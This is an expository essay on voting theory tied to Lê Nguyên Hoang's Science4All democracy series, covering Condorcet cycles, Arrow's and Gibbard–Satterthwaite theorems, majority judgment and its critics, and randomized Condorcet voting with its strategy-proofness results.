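# Science4All's democracy series: voting methods, preference aggregation and the path to Tournesol

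## The series and its first problem: elections without a consistent majority

Science4All is a French-language YouTube channel on mathematics and science, run by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. Its series on democracy, *La démocratie sous l'angle de la théorie des jeux* ("Democracy from the angle of game theory"), is about preference aggregation, which means turning many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision, ranking or score. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for doing this. The Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about it in 1785, was one of the first mathematicians to work on it. Hoang has also done research in the field. He later co-founded Tournesol, a platform that combines many people's comparisons of videos into public scores.

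### Hoang and the channel

Hoang earned an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique in France and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, then went to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. He launched Science4All in April 2012, according to *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the author page of his website. He wanted researchers to write there for a general audience, but many friends promised articles and few delivered, so he wrote much of it himself. Videos followed, and since 2015, as he put it in *What Makes a Published Result Believable?*, he has "gone French and YouTube". From 2016 he worked as a science communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The channel had over 165,000 subscribers according to his speaker's biography for the 2020 AMLD conference, and more than 220,000 according to a later profile, Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*.

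His research on voting predates his move to French videos. In an October 2014 report, *The randomized Condorcet voting system*, he described the voting method he preferred and recommended using it in practice.

The democracy series has at least eleven numbered episodes, and some of them have little to do with ballots. Episode 10 is called "Êtes-vous un hooligan politique ?" ("Are you a political hooligan?"). Its description on BetaSeries presents the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's principle that intuition comes first and reasoning second. On this view, people mostly reach a political verdict at once and then look for arguments to support it. The reading list under the video includes Cass Sunstein on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after a discussion, and work by Dan Kahan and colleagues on motivated numeracy, the tendency of people who are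 good with numbers to use that skill selectively to support the conclusion their political side prefers. Episode 11 is called "Rationnellement irrationnels" ("Rationally irrational").

These episodes matter to voting theory because a voting rule takes the preferences on the ballots as given. If Haidt and Kahan are right, some of those preferences come from snap judgments and group loyalty, and a better way of counting them won't change that. But counting has its own problems, even when every voter is well informed and consistent.

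### The same ballots, different winners

A majority can decide between two options, but with three or more, the counting method matters a great deal. Massart's course notes, *An introduction to social choice theory* (2025), start with an example in which 100 voters rank five candidates, A to E. A has the most first places (33) and wins if that decides the election. In a two-round vote, A and E reach the second round and E wins 64 to 36. Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed adding up each candidate's positions, with one point for a first place, two for a second and so on, and electing the candidate with the lowest total, which here is B. C beats each of the other four in a head-to-head vote.

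Condorcet thought that C should win. An option that a majority prefers to each other option in one-on-one comparisons is now called a Condorcet winner. Its appeal is that there is no rival that most voters would have preferred to it.

Condorcet also found that such an option does not always exist. *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017), a research paper rather than a video, gives an example election with three options, x, y and z.

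| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | x | y | z |
| 31% | z | x | y |
| 42% | y | z | x |

(The 2017 manuscript prints the last ranking as y, x, z. With that order x would win both its duels, so the ranking must be y, z, x for Hoang's conclusion to hold.)

The first two groups put x above y, so x beats y by 58% to 42%. The first and third put y above z, so y beats z by 69% to 31%. The second and third put z above x, so z beats x by 73% to 27%. Majorities therefore prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the cycle arises because any two groups agree on exactly one comparison, so each majority is made up of a different pair of groups. Whichever option wins, at least 58% of the voters prefer one particular alternative to it.

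If this electorate votes in two rounds, as France does for its president, y gets 42% in the first round, z gets 31% and x gets 27%, so x is eliminated. In the second round, y beats z by 69% to 31%. If z withdraws before the first round, the 31% who ranked z first vote for x, their second choice, and x beats y by 58% to 42%. So z loses either way, but y wins if z runs and x wins if z withdraws. Voting theorists call such a candidate a spoiler.

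A different rule would not help here if it follows the majority when only two candidates stand. If it elected x, it would have to switch to z if y withdrew, and if it elected z, it would have to switch to y if x withdrew.

If voters ranked three candidates at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 8.8% of the time. Cycles are rarer in real elections. Of 189 ranked-ballot elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022, only one, a 2021 Minneapolis City Council race, contained a cycle. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Condorcet did not regard cycles as an obstacle to pairwise voting and spent several pages of his 1785 *Essai* on how to proceed when one occurs.

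### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that takes in the voters' rankings of three or more options and returns a ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to be transitive: if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z, which excludes cycles. Arrow showed that no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

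- **Universality.** The rule returns a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter ranks A above B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group orders A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B. Where the voters place C makes no difference.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single voter always gets their own ranking adopted, whatever the others submit.

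Massart illustrates the third condition, which is the least obvious, with a diner who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry but switches the order to strawberry on noticing that there is also vanilla. The two-round vote above fails in the same way, because the choice between x and y depends on whether z is running. Massart's real-world example is the French presidential election of 2002.

The 27/31/42 election also helps show why the conditions clash. A set of voters is decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever all of them do. Suppose the 27% and the 31% are decisive together, and so are the 27% and the 42%. (Under majority rule both coalitions would be, with 58% and 69% of the vote.) Everyone in the first coalition ranks x above y, and everyone in the second ranks y above z, so the collective ranking must do both. By transitivity, it must also rank x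 above z. But only the 27% rank x above z, while the other 73% rank z above x. By independence, this result cannot depend on where voters placed y, so the 27% can impose x over z by themselves. In general, the voters common to two decisive coalitions are decisive on their own.

One can show that, for any voter, either that voter is a dictator or all the others together are decisive. Suppose there is no dictator. Then everybody except Anne is decisive, and so is everybody except Bob, so by the step above everybody except Anne and Bob is decisive too. Repeating this step removes voters one at a time until the decisive coalition is empty. But if an empty coalition were decisive, the group would rank A above B even when every voter preferred B, which contradicts unanimity. So there must be a dictator.

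Massart credits this proof to the mathematician Terence Tao. It adds two assumptions that Arrow did not need: the rule treats all candidates alike, and additional support for a candidate never hurts that candidate. These assumptions shorten the proof without changing the conflict it demonstrates.

Universality matters more to the argument than it seems to, because the proof needs electorates as awkward as Hoang's. Many real questions do not produce them. In a vote on room temperature, another of Massart's examples, hardly anybody would rank 22 degrees first, 14 second and 18 third. If the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite, a Condorcet winner always exists, ties aside. Hoang traces this result to Duncan Black's work of 1958. The options in the 27/31/42 election cannot be arranged along a line in this way, because whichever one is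 in the middle, one of the groups ranks it last.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow assumed that voters report their true preferences. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the two-round vote is not strategy-proof. The 31% who prefer z, then x, then y end up with y, their last choice. Suppose there are 100 voters, and members of this group switch one by one to ranking x first and z second. After three have switched, x has 30 first places and z has 28, so x faces y in the second round and wins 58 to 42. One of those three ballots changed the winner from y to x, so the voter who cast it gained by misreporting.

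Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that nearly every rule has this weakness. If a rule picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and at least three candidates can win, then either the rule has a dictator or, for some combination of preferences, a voter gets a better result by misreporting.

The result is closely related to Arrow's. If gaining support could make a candidate lose, a voter who had come to prefer that candidate would do better to submit their old ballot. A strategy-proof rule therefore never lets added support hurt a candidate, and Massart shows that such a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The argument about decisive coalitions then leads to a dictator again.

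### Room for choice

Each of the theorems shows that no voting rule meets a whole list of conditions in every possible election. A rule can fall short very rarely or all the time, so the theorems do not imply that all voting methods are equally bad. Condorcet's pairwise method fails to pick a winner only when there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality and two-round voting can fail to elect a Condorcet winner even when there is one, as in Massart's first example, where C beats every rival head to head but wins under neither rule.

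Manipulation also does more harm under some rules than others. Massart imagines an election by Borda's method with two ordinary politicians, A and B, and two extremists, C and D, whom everybody ranks third and fourth. Sixty voters prefer A and forty prefer B, so A wins if all are sincere. If B's supporters move A to the bottom of their ballots, below the extremists, B wins. If A's supporters then do the same to B, C wins, which all 100 voters consider worse than either A or B. Borda replied to this sort of worry that he meant his method for honest people. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A voter may have a reason to withhold approval from a second choice, but never from a favourite. Massart considers this fairly harmless, calls approval voting far better than anything now in political use, and ranks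 two-round voting second to last. He argues from constructed examples, and neither his argument nor the theorems show how often real voters would behave this way. Hoang's 2017 paper reviews the impossibility results on its second page and ends by recommending a method that draws the winner by lot when no option beats all the others.

Arrow's theorem is also limited to rules that work from rankings. If voters instead grade each candidate without regard to who else is standing, a candidate's average or median grade stays the same when a rival withdraws, and the spoiler problem disappears. Voters who stretch their grades to fit the field would bring the problem back. In a Collège de France account of their work, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki cite the paradoxes of Condorcet and Arrow as reasons to give up majority voting. Their alternative, majority judgment, elects the candidate with the highest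 median grade. Les maths en scène's exhibition panel on graded methods, *Choisir ensemble en évaluant les candidats* (2026), notes that they get around Arrow's theorem but do not always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Grading also does not end strategic voting, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers any procedure that does not rely on chance, whatever form the ballots take.

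## Majority judgment: grading candidates instead of ranking them

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki first published majority judgment in 2007. They had studied how judges score figure skating, wine and piano playing, and concluded that voters could grade candidates the same way instead of ranking them.

### From grades to a winner

Each voter gives every candidate one of seven grades. The French scale is *Excellent, Très bien, Bien, Assez bien, Passable, Insuffisant, À rejeter* (roughly Excellent, Very good, Good, Fairly good, Fair, Poor and Reject). A candidate's majority grade is the highest grade that more than half the voters give or exceed. This is the middle grade when the candidate's grades are sorted from best to worst, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even. The candidate with the highest majority grade wins.

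Suppose Claire, David and Emma are choosing between A and B.

| | Claire | David | Emma | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Fair | Reject | Fair |
| B | Very good | Poor | Very good | Very good |

B wins, although Claire and David both grade A higher than B.

Candidates often share a majority grade. The tie-break removes one copy of that grade from each tied candidate and finds their new majority grades, repeating until they differ. Laraki (2022), in *Pourquoi le jugement majoritaire*, gives an example with five voters. X has Very good, Good, Good, Fair, Fair, and Y has Very good, Very good, Good, Fair, Poor. Both have the majority grade Good. Removing one Good from each lowers both majority grades to Fair. Removing one Fair from each then leaves X with Very good, Good, Fair and Y with Very good, Very good, Poor. Y wins because its majority grade is now Very good, while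 X's is Good. Two candidates stay tied only if they have the same number of each grade.

With a few hundred voters or more, there is a shortcut for ranking candidates who share a majority grade. *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire* (Balinski, 2018) illustrates it with a poll from the week before the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou both had the majority grade Fairly good. Of all respondents, 45.05% graded Hollande higher than that and 43.28% graded him lower. For Bayrou the figures were 34.06% and 40.70%. The largest of these four groups decides, and it was the one that graded Hollande higher, so he finished ahead. Bayrou came second of ten candidates, though only 9.1% of respondents would have voted for him under the ordinary rule, which put him fifth. Marine Le Pen fell from third under the ordinary rule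 to eighth under majority judgment.

### What the grades have to mean

Majority judgment escapes Arrow's theorem because grades carry more information than rankings, but this also means the result can change when nobody's ranking does. Suppose David is a harsh grader, and a more generous person with the same opinions would have given A Excellent and B Very good. If David had given those grades, he and Claire would still prefer A and Emma would still prefer B, but A would have two Excellents and win.

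So the method assumes that voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. This was the most difficult question in the discussion when Balinski and Laraki presented the method at the Collège de France. The economist Jean-François Laslier also finds the assumption doubtful and impossible to check, but in *L'étrange « Jugement Majoritaire »* (2017) he sets it aside to concentrate on the median. Laraki replies in *Electoral reform* (2022) that other ballots are no clearer. He argues that two Excellents have much more in common than two first places, since one voter may put a candidate first for being excellent and another for being merely the least bad.

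That is a good answer to anyone who defends first-past-the-post as a measure of support, but a weaker one to defenders of Condorcet's method, which uses only whether each voter prefers A to B and never compares one voter's "Good" with another's. Majority judgment does assume less about the scale than averaging does. Finding a median requires only the order of the grades, while an average requires a number for each grade, and therefore a decision on whether the step from Poor to Fair is as large as the step from Good to Very good.

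### Exaggeration and strategic voting

The median also resists exaggeration. Laraki compares it to the median wage, which stays the same when the highest earners get a rise, while the average goes up. In his voting example, 51% of voters find X Excellent and Y Fair, and the other 49% think the reverse. X wins, and would still win if the 49% all marked X down to Reject, because a majority would still grade X Excellent. If the highest average won instead, with 1 point for Excellent, 0 for Fair and −1 for Reject, the same change would take X from 0.51 to 0.02, and Y would win with 0.49. Y would win even if only 3% of the voters marked X down.

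Claire can do better than X's opponents. She wants A to win, so she lowers B from Very good to Reject. B's grades are now Very good, Poor and Reject, so its majority grade drops to Poor and A wins with Fair. David could get the same result by raising A to Excellent.

Claire has no reason to lie if she only wants B's final grade to be as close as possible to her own opinion. If she votes honestly, B's final grade is Very good, which is what she thinks B deserves. If she lies, it is Poor. No voter with the same goal has a reason to lie about any candidate. A voter whose grade is above the median cannot raise the median by giving a higher grade, and giving a lower one can only move the median further from their opinion. The same is true in reverse for a voter whose grade is below the median. But if Claire cares about who wins, she may want B to get a grade she thinks is unfair, which would give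 her a reason to lie.

The first half of this is a known property of medians. Hoang's 2017 paper cites Hervé Moulin's 1980 result that choosing the median is strategy-proof when the options lie along a line and each voter wants the outcome near their own position. Hoang objects that politicians may refuse to be placed on an official left-right line. Grades avoid this problem because their order is agreed, but an election still has to choose a person, not a grade.

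Balinski and Laraki proved that Claire's situation cannot arise between two candidates when the electorate is polarized, meaning that the more a voter likes one of them, the less they like the other. Then majority judgment elects the candidate whom most voters prefer, even if every voter with a motive to exaggerate does so. Claire can manipulate the result because she likes both candidates and David likes neither.

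Laslier gives a larger example, due to the mathematician Warren Smith and modelled on the American election of 2000, with marks out of 20.

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The medians are 6 for Nader, 4 for Gore and 0 for Bush, so Nader wins with the wholehearted support of 3% of the voters. Gore's supporters would have done better to give Nader 0, and Gore would have won if about 2% of the electorate had done so. Balinski calls the example fiction because real voters do not fall into three uniform blocks, and with these marks Nader would even beat Bush head to head. He is right about the marks, but the incentive to lower Nader's grade does not depend on such neat blocks. Laraki cites experiments reported in his book with Balinski, in which majority judgment and Condorcet's method were the hardest to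 manipulate and averaging and Borda's method the easiest. These results support the claim that majority judgment is more resistant to manipulation than averaging or Borda's method, but they don't show that it is strategy-proof.

### Grades or head-to-head majorities

Balinski and Laraki also argue that a head-to-head vote lets voters express too little, even when there are only two candidates. The second round of the 2017 French presidential election, between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, drew 5.5 million fewer valid votes than the first. Many people did not want to support either candidate. Laraki points out that with grades, these voters could have graded one Poor and the other Reject.

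A further argument is what Balinski and Laraki call the domination paradox.

| Share of voters | Grade for X | Grade for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Fair |
| 30% | Excellent | Reject |
| 36% | Fair | Excellent |
| 24% | Reject | Fair |

In total, X gets 40% Excellent, 36% Fair and 24% Reject, and Y gets 36%, 34% and 30%. Majority judgment elects X, which has more Excellents and fewer Rejects, but Condorcet's method elects Y because 60% of the voters prefer Y. Laraki concludes that electing the Condorcet winner cannot be a basic requirement of a good voting rule. His argument depends on the assumption that voters mean the same thing by each grade, since the totals treat one voter's Excellent as equal to another's.

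Hoang instead favoured randomized Condorcet voting. In his 2017 paper, he holds that a good rule must elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. He doesn't compare his preferred method with majority judgment in the paper, and he cites nothing by Balinski or Laraki. In his model, a voter's preferences between possible results follow entirely from a ranking of the candidates, and he concludes that studying ranked ballots is enough.

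Balinski rejects this view of a ballot. He says a grade measures a candidate's merit, not how pleased the voter would be with the result. Many left-wing voters were very relieved when Jacques Chirac beat Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002, but could still have graded Chirac Fair or Poor. Laraki lists randomized Condorcet voting among the ranking methods that suffer from the domination paradox.

### Majority judgment in France

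The first trials took place outside polling stations. According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, researchers invited people who had just voted in the first round of the 2007 and 2012 presidential elections, and in the 2011 Socialist primary, to fill in a second ballot with grades. Macron's party, La République en marche, later used the method to choose about 3,000 local representatives. Les maths en scène also lists voluntary associations and wine competitions among the method's users.

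Paris adopted majority judgment for its participatory budget in 2021, when residents' votes allocated 75 million euros to 65 projects. Majority judgment removes the need to abandon a favourite who has no chance, but a voter can still gain by marking down a rival, as Claire's ballot shows. Ville de Paris (2021) therefore overstated the benefit when it told voters that tactical voting disappears because they can judge several projects favourably.

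The largest political test was the Primaire populaire of January 2022, an online vote that activists organised to find a single left-wing candidate for the presidential election. The Connexion reported that 467,000 people registered and 392,738 of them voted between 27 and 30 January, a turnout of 84%. They used five grades, from Very good to Poor. The former justice minister Christiane Taubira won with a grade of Good. According to Terzo Giornale, the Green candidate Yannick Jadot and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon followed, both with Fairly good, and the tie-break put Jadot ahead. Pierre Larrouturou, a member of the European Parliament, came fourth, and the Socialist Anne Hidalgo came fifth with Fair.

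The organisers put Jadot, Mélenchon and Hidalgo on the ballot even though all three had refused to take part. International Business Times described the vote as unofficial and non-binding. Laraki thinks the method worked extremely well, because voters used the whole scale and the ranking was clear. The primary showed that hundreds of thousands of people can fill in such a ballot, but it is a poor test of whether they do so honestly. Two weeks earlier, according to a report in *Le Figaro* that Laraki quotes, someone at a Socialist Party meeting had urged members to register in large numbers and vote tactically to protect Hidalgo. We can't tell from her fifth place how many followed that advice.

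### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that the winner may be a candidate whom almost everybody likes less than a rival. Foulques Renard, a local government official in charge of democratic participation, discusses an example of Laslier's with 101 voters in *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ?* (2023). The article appeared in La Grande Conversation, the review of the think tank Terra Nova. In the example, fifty voters grade candidate A Excellent and candidate B Very good, fifty grade A Fair and B Reject, and one grades A Fair and B Fairly good. B wins with a median grade of Fairly good against A's Fair, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A.

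Balinski had already dismissed Laslier's version as absurdly unlikely. Its result depends on the one voter in the middle, with a huge gap in the grades on either side, and he says no experiment with a hundred or more voters has ever produced such a gap.

Renard's more general point is that published results show how many voters gave each grade to each candidate, but not which voters. In one of his examples, the same totals are compatible with 57% of voters preferring the winner to the runner-up and with only 25% doing so. He then applied this to the Primaire populaire, whose organisers had not published the individual ballots. Using estimates of the totals, he built one set of ballots in which 54% preferred Jadot to Taubira, and another in which 51% preferred Mélenchon to her. He does not claim that either happened, and asks organisers to publish anonymised ballots so that anyone can check.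 Defenders of majority judgment answer the complaint that it can contradict a head-to-head majority by citing the domination paradox. They argue that such a majority can pick the worse-graded candidate, so departing from it is no fault, but they have less reason to resist publishing the ballots.

Another objection is that voters can hurt their favourite by turning up to vote. In Laslier's example, nine friends grade two restaurants and choose A. Two more friends arrive, grade A Excellent and B Very good, and the group switches to B. Their high grades shift the middle of both lists up by one place, which leaves A's majority grade unchanged but lifts B's from Fair to Good. Balinski replies that this happens only when B's grades have a gap at exactly the right place, which is practically impossible in a large electorate. He adds that no method can always avoid this problem and always elect the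 Condorcet winner, so critics cannot fairly demand both.

Renard (2023), in *Jugement majoritaire (II)*, examines the median through the example of a town choosing a site for a library, where residents grade each site by how close it is to their homes. A central site gets a majority grade of Very good. A site in the middle of a dense northern district gets Excellent, because just over half the residents live close by. The northern site wins even though everyone in the south grades it Poor or worse, and it would still win however far away they lived. In an election, he argues, using the median favours a candidate who delights 51% of the voters and appals the rest.

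The effect can be large even in an evenly spread electorate. Suppose voters are spread along a left-right line, with 49% on the left half and 51% on the right, and grade candidates by distance. The Condorcet winner is just right of centre. The candidate with the best median grade is about three quarters of the way from the left end to the right, because the shortest stretch of the line containing half the electorate is centred there. Laslier, who uses this electorate, says the method amounts to choosing which half of the population to neglect.

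Balinski answers that nobody is neglected, since any voter who changes a grade may move the median grade. He also thinks it an advantage that candidates need not all crowd into the centre. Laraki, writing a year before Renard, accepts that a candidate with 51% Excellent and 49% Reject can beat a more consensual one. But a rival with as many Excellents and fewer Rejects would do better, so candidates have a reason to court their opponents' voters too. And a candidate whom a majority rejects cannot win unless majorities reject all the others.

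Laraki's main defence is that nobody can tell from the ballots whether those 49% really reject the candidate or are exaggerating to help someone else. A rule that gave strong feelings more weight would also reward exaggeration. Renard largely concedes this. He would keep the verbal grades and replace the median with a sum that favours consensus, and he admits that strategic voting would then return. He expects it only from voters strongly attached to particular candidates, and says experiments would be needed to show how many there are.

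## Randomized Condorcet voting: letting a lottery settle the cycle

Randomized Condorcet voting, the method Hoang prefers, uses a lottery only when there is no Condorcet winner. The lottery's probabilities depend on the head-to-head results.

Condorcet saw an election as a way of finding out which candidate is best, and he trusted a wide majority more than a narrow one. So instead of using a lottery to break a cycle, he went through the majorities from widest to narrowest and rejected any that contradicted those he had already accepted, as the mathematician Rémi Peyre explains in *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie* (2017). In the 27/31/42 election, he would accept that z is better than x (73%) and that y is better than z (69%), then reject the 58% majority for x over y, so y would win. Voters can sometimes exploit this method by deliberately creating a cycle that it breaks in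 their favor.

### From Kreweras to Hoang

Kreweras had the idea of using a lottery in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it independently, in much more detail, in 1984. Researchers now usually call the method maximal lotteries. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) lists several later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. One of the economists was Laslier, the critic of majority judgment.

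Peyre presented the idea to French readers in 2012, in articles for *Images des Mathématiques*, published by the national research organisation CNRS. The articles introduced Hoang to social choice theory. One, "La quête du Graal électoral" ("The quest for the electoral Grail"), sketched the proof of what became Hoang's central theorem. Hoang's 2014 report, *The randomized Condorcet voting system*, already contained his main results, and his journal paper followed in 2017. He also explained the method in two French YouTube videos, which Brandl and colleagues described as immensely popular. In France the method is called *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*.

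### A lottery that no other lottery beats

We can compare two lotteries by drawing one option from each and checking which option a majority prefers. A majority prefers lottery L to lottery M if L's option is more likely to win this duel than to lose it. Let a(i, j) be 1 if a majority prefers i to j, −1 if a majority prefers j to i, and 0 otherwise. If L gives option i the probability p(i) and M gives option j the probability q(j), a majority prefers L to M when the sum of p(i) × q(j) × a(i, j) over all pairs is positive.

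Hoang illustrates this with the cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. He compares choosing z with a lottery that gives x a probability of 2/3 and y a probability of 1/3. The lottery draws x, which loses to z, two times out of three. It draws y, which beats z, one time out of three. So a majority prefers z to this lottery.

Even when the options form a cycle, there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats. To see why, imagine two players who each secretly name an option. The player whose option wins the duel takes one euro from the other. With the cycle above, this is rock, paper, scissors. Players may choose at random, so a strategy is a lottery over the options. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every such game has a value, an average gain that one player can guarantee and the other can keep the first from exceeding. Both players here have the same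 choices and payoffs, so the value is zero. Some strategy therefore never loses money on average, whatever the opponent does, and this is the unbeaten lottery. If no duel between two options ends in a tie, there is only one such lottery.

For the 27/31/42 election, it is enough to check the lottery against each single option, because every other lottery is a mixture of these.

- Against x, the lottery wins when it draws z and loses when it draws y, so z must be at least as likely as y.
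- Against y, it wins with x and loses with z, so x must be at least as likely as z.
- Against z, it wins with y and loses with x, so y must be at least as likely as x.

All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each option gets 1/3. With more options, a computer can quickly solve the corresponding inequalities. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1, since naming it never loses the game.

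The method also limits the damage extra candidates can do. Removing an option that has no chance of winning leaves the lottery unchanged. In another of Hoang's examples, three similar candidates replace z. Each of them loses to y and beats x, and the three form a cycle among themselves. x and y still get 1/3 each, and the three newcomers share the remaining third. But a candidate with a real chance of winning can still be a spoiler. If z withdraws from the 27/31/42 election, x's chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 1.

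### Counting the size of each majority

Hoang's version treats a majority of 51% exactly like one of 97%. Other researchers count the margins, so the winner of each duel in the game gains the margin of victory and the loser loses the same amount. In the 27/31/42 election, x beats y by 16 points, y beats z by 38 and z beats x by 46. The unbeaten lottery now gives x 38%, y 46% and z 16%. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin of the duel between the other two.

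The two versions can give very different results. Brandl and colleagues imagine 100 voters, of whom 49 rank the candidates c, a, b, 48 rank them a, b, c, and 3 rank them b, c, a. These ballots form a cycle, so Hoang's version gives b a one-in-three chance of winning, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. The version that uses margins gives b a 4% chance, c 94% and a 2%.

They also constructed an election with nine options and five voters in which Hoang's version gives every option a 1/9 chance, though all five voters would be better off if the chances of three options went to three others. They proved that counting margins directly is the only version that always avoids this kind of waste, but their simulations of Hoang's version never produced an example of it. The stronger argument for margins is the 97-to-3 case, where Hoang's version ignores almost everything the voters agree on.

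### Hoang's guarantee

Hoang prefers his version because it discourages lying. To prove this, he first has to define when a voter prefers one lottery to another. He assumes that a voter prefers lottery L to lottery M if an option drawn from L is more likely to be above one drawn from M in their ranking than below it.

His main theorem covers elections with a Condorcet winner. If some voters who share the same ranking submit false ballots while everyone else votes honestly, they cannot get a lottery they prefer to the Condorcet winner, however many of them there are.

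The proof uses the fact that these voters can reverse only majorities they agree with. If they disagree with a majority, their honest ballots already count against it, so lying cannot add to the opposition. Let w be the true Condorcet winner. Any option they prefer to w still loses to w after they lie, so any option that now beats w must be one they like less. The unbeaten lottery is at least as likely to draw an option that beats w as one that loses to w, because otherwise w would beat the lottery. The liars are therefore at least as likely to get something worse than w as something better.

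Hoang tests this on 15 voters.

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | x, y, z |
| 3 | y, x, z |
| 3 | y, z, x |
| 2 | z, y, x |

With honest ballots, y is the Condorcet winner, because it beats x by 8 to 7 and z by 13 to 2. If the first seven voters instead report x, z, y, they create a cycle: z beats y by 9 to 6, while y still beats x by 8 to 7 and x still beats z by 10 to 5. The Schulze method, an extension of Condorcet's method, removes the narrowest majority, which is the one for y over x. It therefore elects x, the favourite of the seven voters who misreported. Condorcet's own procedure would also elect x.

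Randomized Condorcet voting gives each option a probability of 1/3 instead. The seven now have a one-in-three chance of an option they prefer to y and a one-in-three chance of one they like less than y, so they have gained nothing by Hoang's definition.

If the lottery counted margins, the seven would again be tempted to lie. The false cycle has margins of 1, 5 and 3 votes, so x would win with probability 3/9, y with 5/9 and z with 1/9, and the seven would be three times as likely to gain as to lose. Brandl and colleagues proved that a single voter cannot gain from lying under either version if there is a Condorcet winner, but here at least six voters have to lie to reverse the majority for y over z, and Hoang's guarantee covers such groups.

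He also proved that randomized Condorcet voting is the only rule with this guarantee among those that use only the winner of each duel. A rule that uses margins can have the guarantee, but only if it gives the same lottery as his method whenever there are no ties and the margins add up to less than 100% of the electorate. In the false cycle above, the margins add up to 9 votes out of 15, or 60%. Hoang suspects that rules with the guarantee can differ when the margins are more extreme.

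### Coalitions with different rankings

Voters with different rankings can still gain by working together. Hoang proved that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners can prevent this, and his proof uses only seven voters.

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, w, z |
| 1 | z, x, w, y |
| 1 | x, w, y, z |
| 2 | y, w, z, x |
| 2 | z, w, x, y |

Here w beats every other option by 4 to 3. If the first two voters move w to last place, w loses to y and z, while x, y and z form a cycle. Randomized Condorcet voting then gives x, y and z each a 1/3 chance of winning. The first voter prefers both x and y to w, and the second prefers both z and x, so each has a 2/3 chance of a better result. Hoang shows that these false ballots could also have come from three other electorates, each with a different true Condorcet winner. To discourage lying in those three cases, a rule must use exactly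 this lottery, so it cannot discourage the two voters here from lying.

If honest opinions lie along one axis, as in the vote on room temperature, no coalition can gain by lying under randomized Condorcet voting, however varied its members' rankings. Hoang proves the same for electorates whose voters can be lined up so that, for any two candidates, those who prefer one stand to the left of those who prefer the other. Unlike Moulin's median rule, Hoang's method doesn't require an official axis or ballots that fit it. The guarantee holds even if the liars submit rankings that don't fit the axis.

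### What a voter can still gain

Hoang's definition does not account for how much a voter prefers one option to another. Suppose each of the seven voters in his 15-voter example values x at 1 and z at 0. The false ballots replace a certain win for y with an equal chance of winning for each option.

| Value of y | Honest result | Average result after lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
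| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

A voter who values y at 0.1 gives up very little for a one-in-three chance of getting x, so lying raises that voter's expected value. Hoang acknowledges that his method is not strategy-proof for voters who maximise expected value. He adds that real voters may be more cautious than his definition assumes, and so less willing to gamble when a Condorcet winner exists.

When there is a real cycle, cautious voters face the opposite temptation. In the 27/31/42 election, the 27% who rank x, y, z can report y, x, z, which makes y the Condorcet winner. They then get their second choice for certain instead of an equal lottery. Under Hoang's definition they are indifferent between the two, but any of them who values y at more than 0.5 gains.

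Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with at least three options, only one strategy-proof rule treats all voters equally and always elects an option that everybody ranks first. It draws one ballot at random and elects that ballot's first choice. Voters have no reason to lie, whatever values they attach to the options, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. But in the 15-voter example, y would win only 40% of the time.

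A strategy-proof rule can do somewhat better for Condorcet winners if it gives up the promise to elect a unanimous favourite. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2024) proved in *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes* that a strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner at most a 2/m chance of being elected, where m is the number of options. One rule achieves this by making each option's chance proportional to the number of duels it wins. A Condorcet winner then gets a 2/3 chance with three options, but only 1/5 with ten.

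Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, found one narrow case in which an assumption about voters' values makes Hoang's method strategy-proof. There must be three options, and every voter must value their second choice exactly halfway between the other two. Ties aside, Hoang's method is then also the only strategy-proof rule that always elects Condorcet winners.

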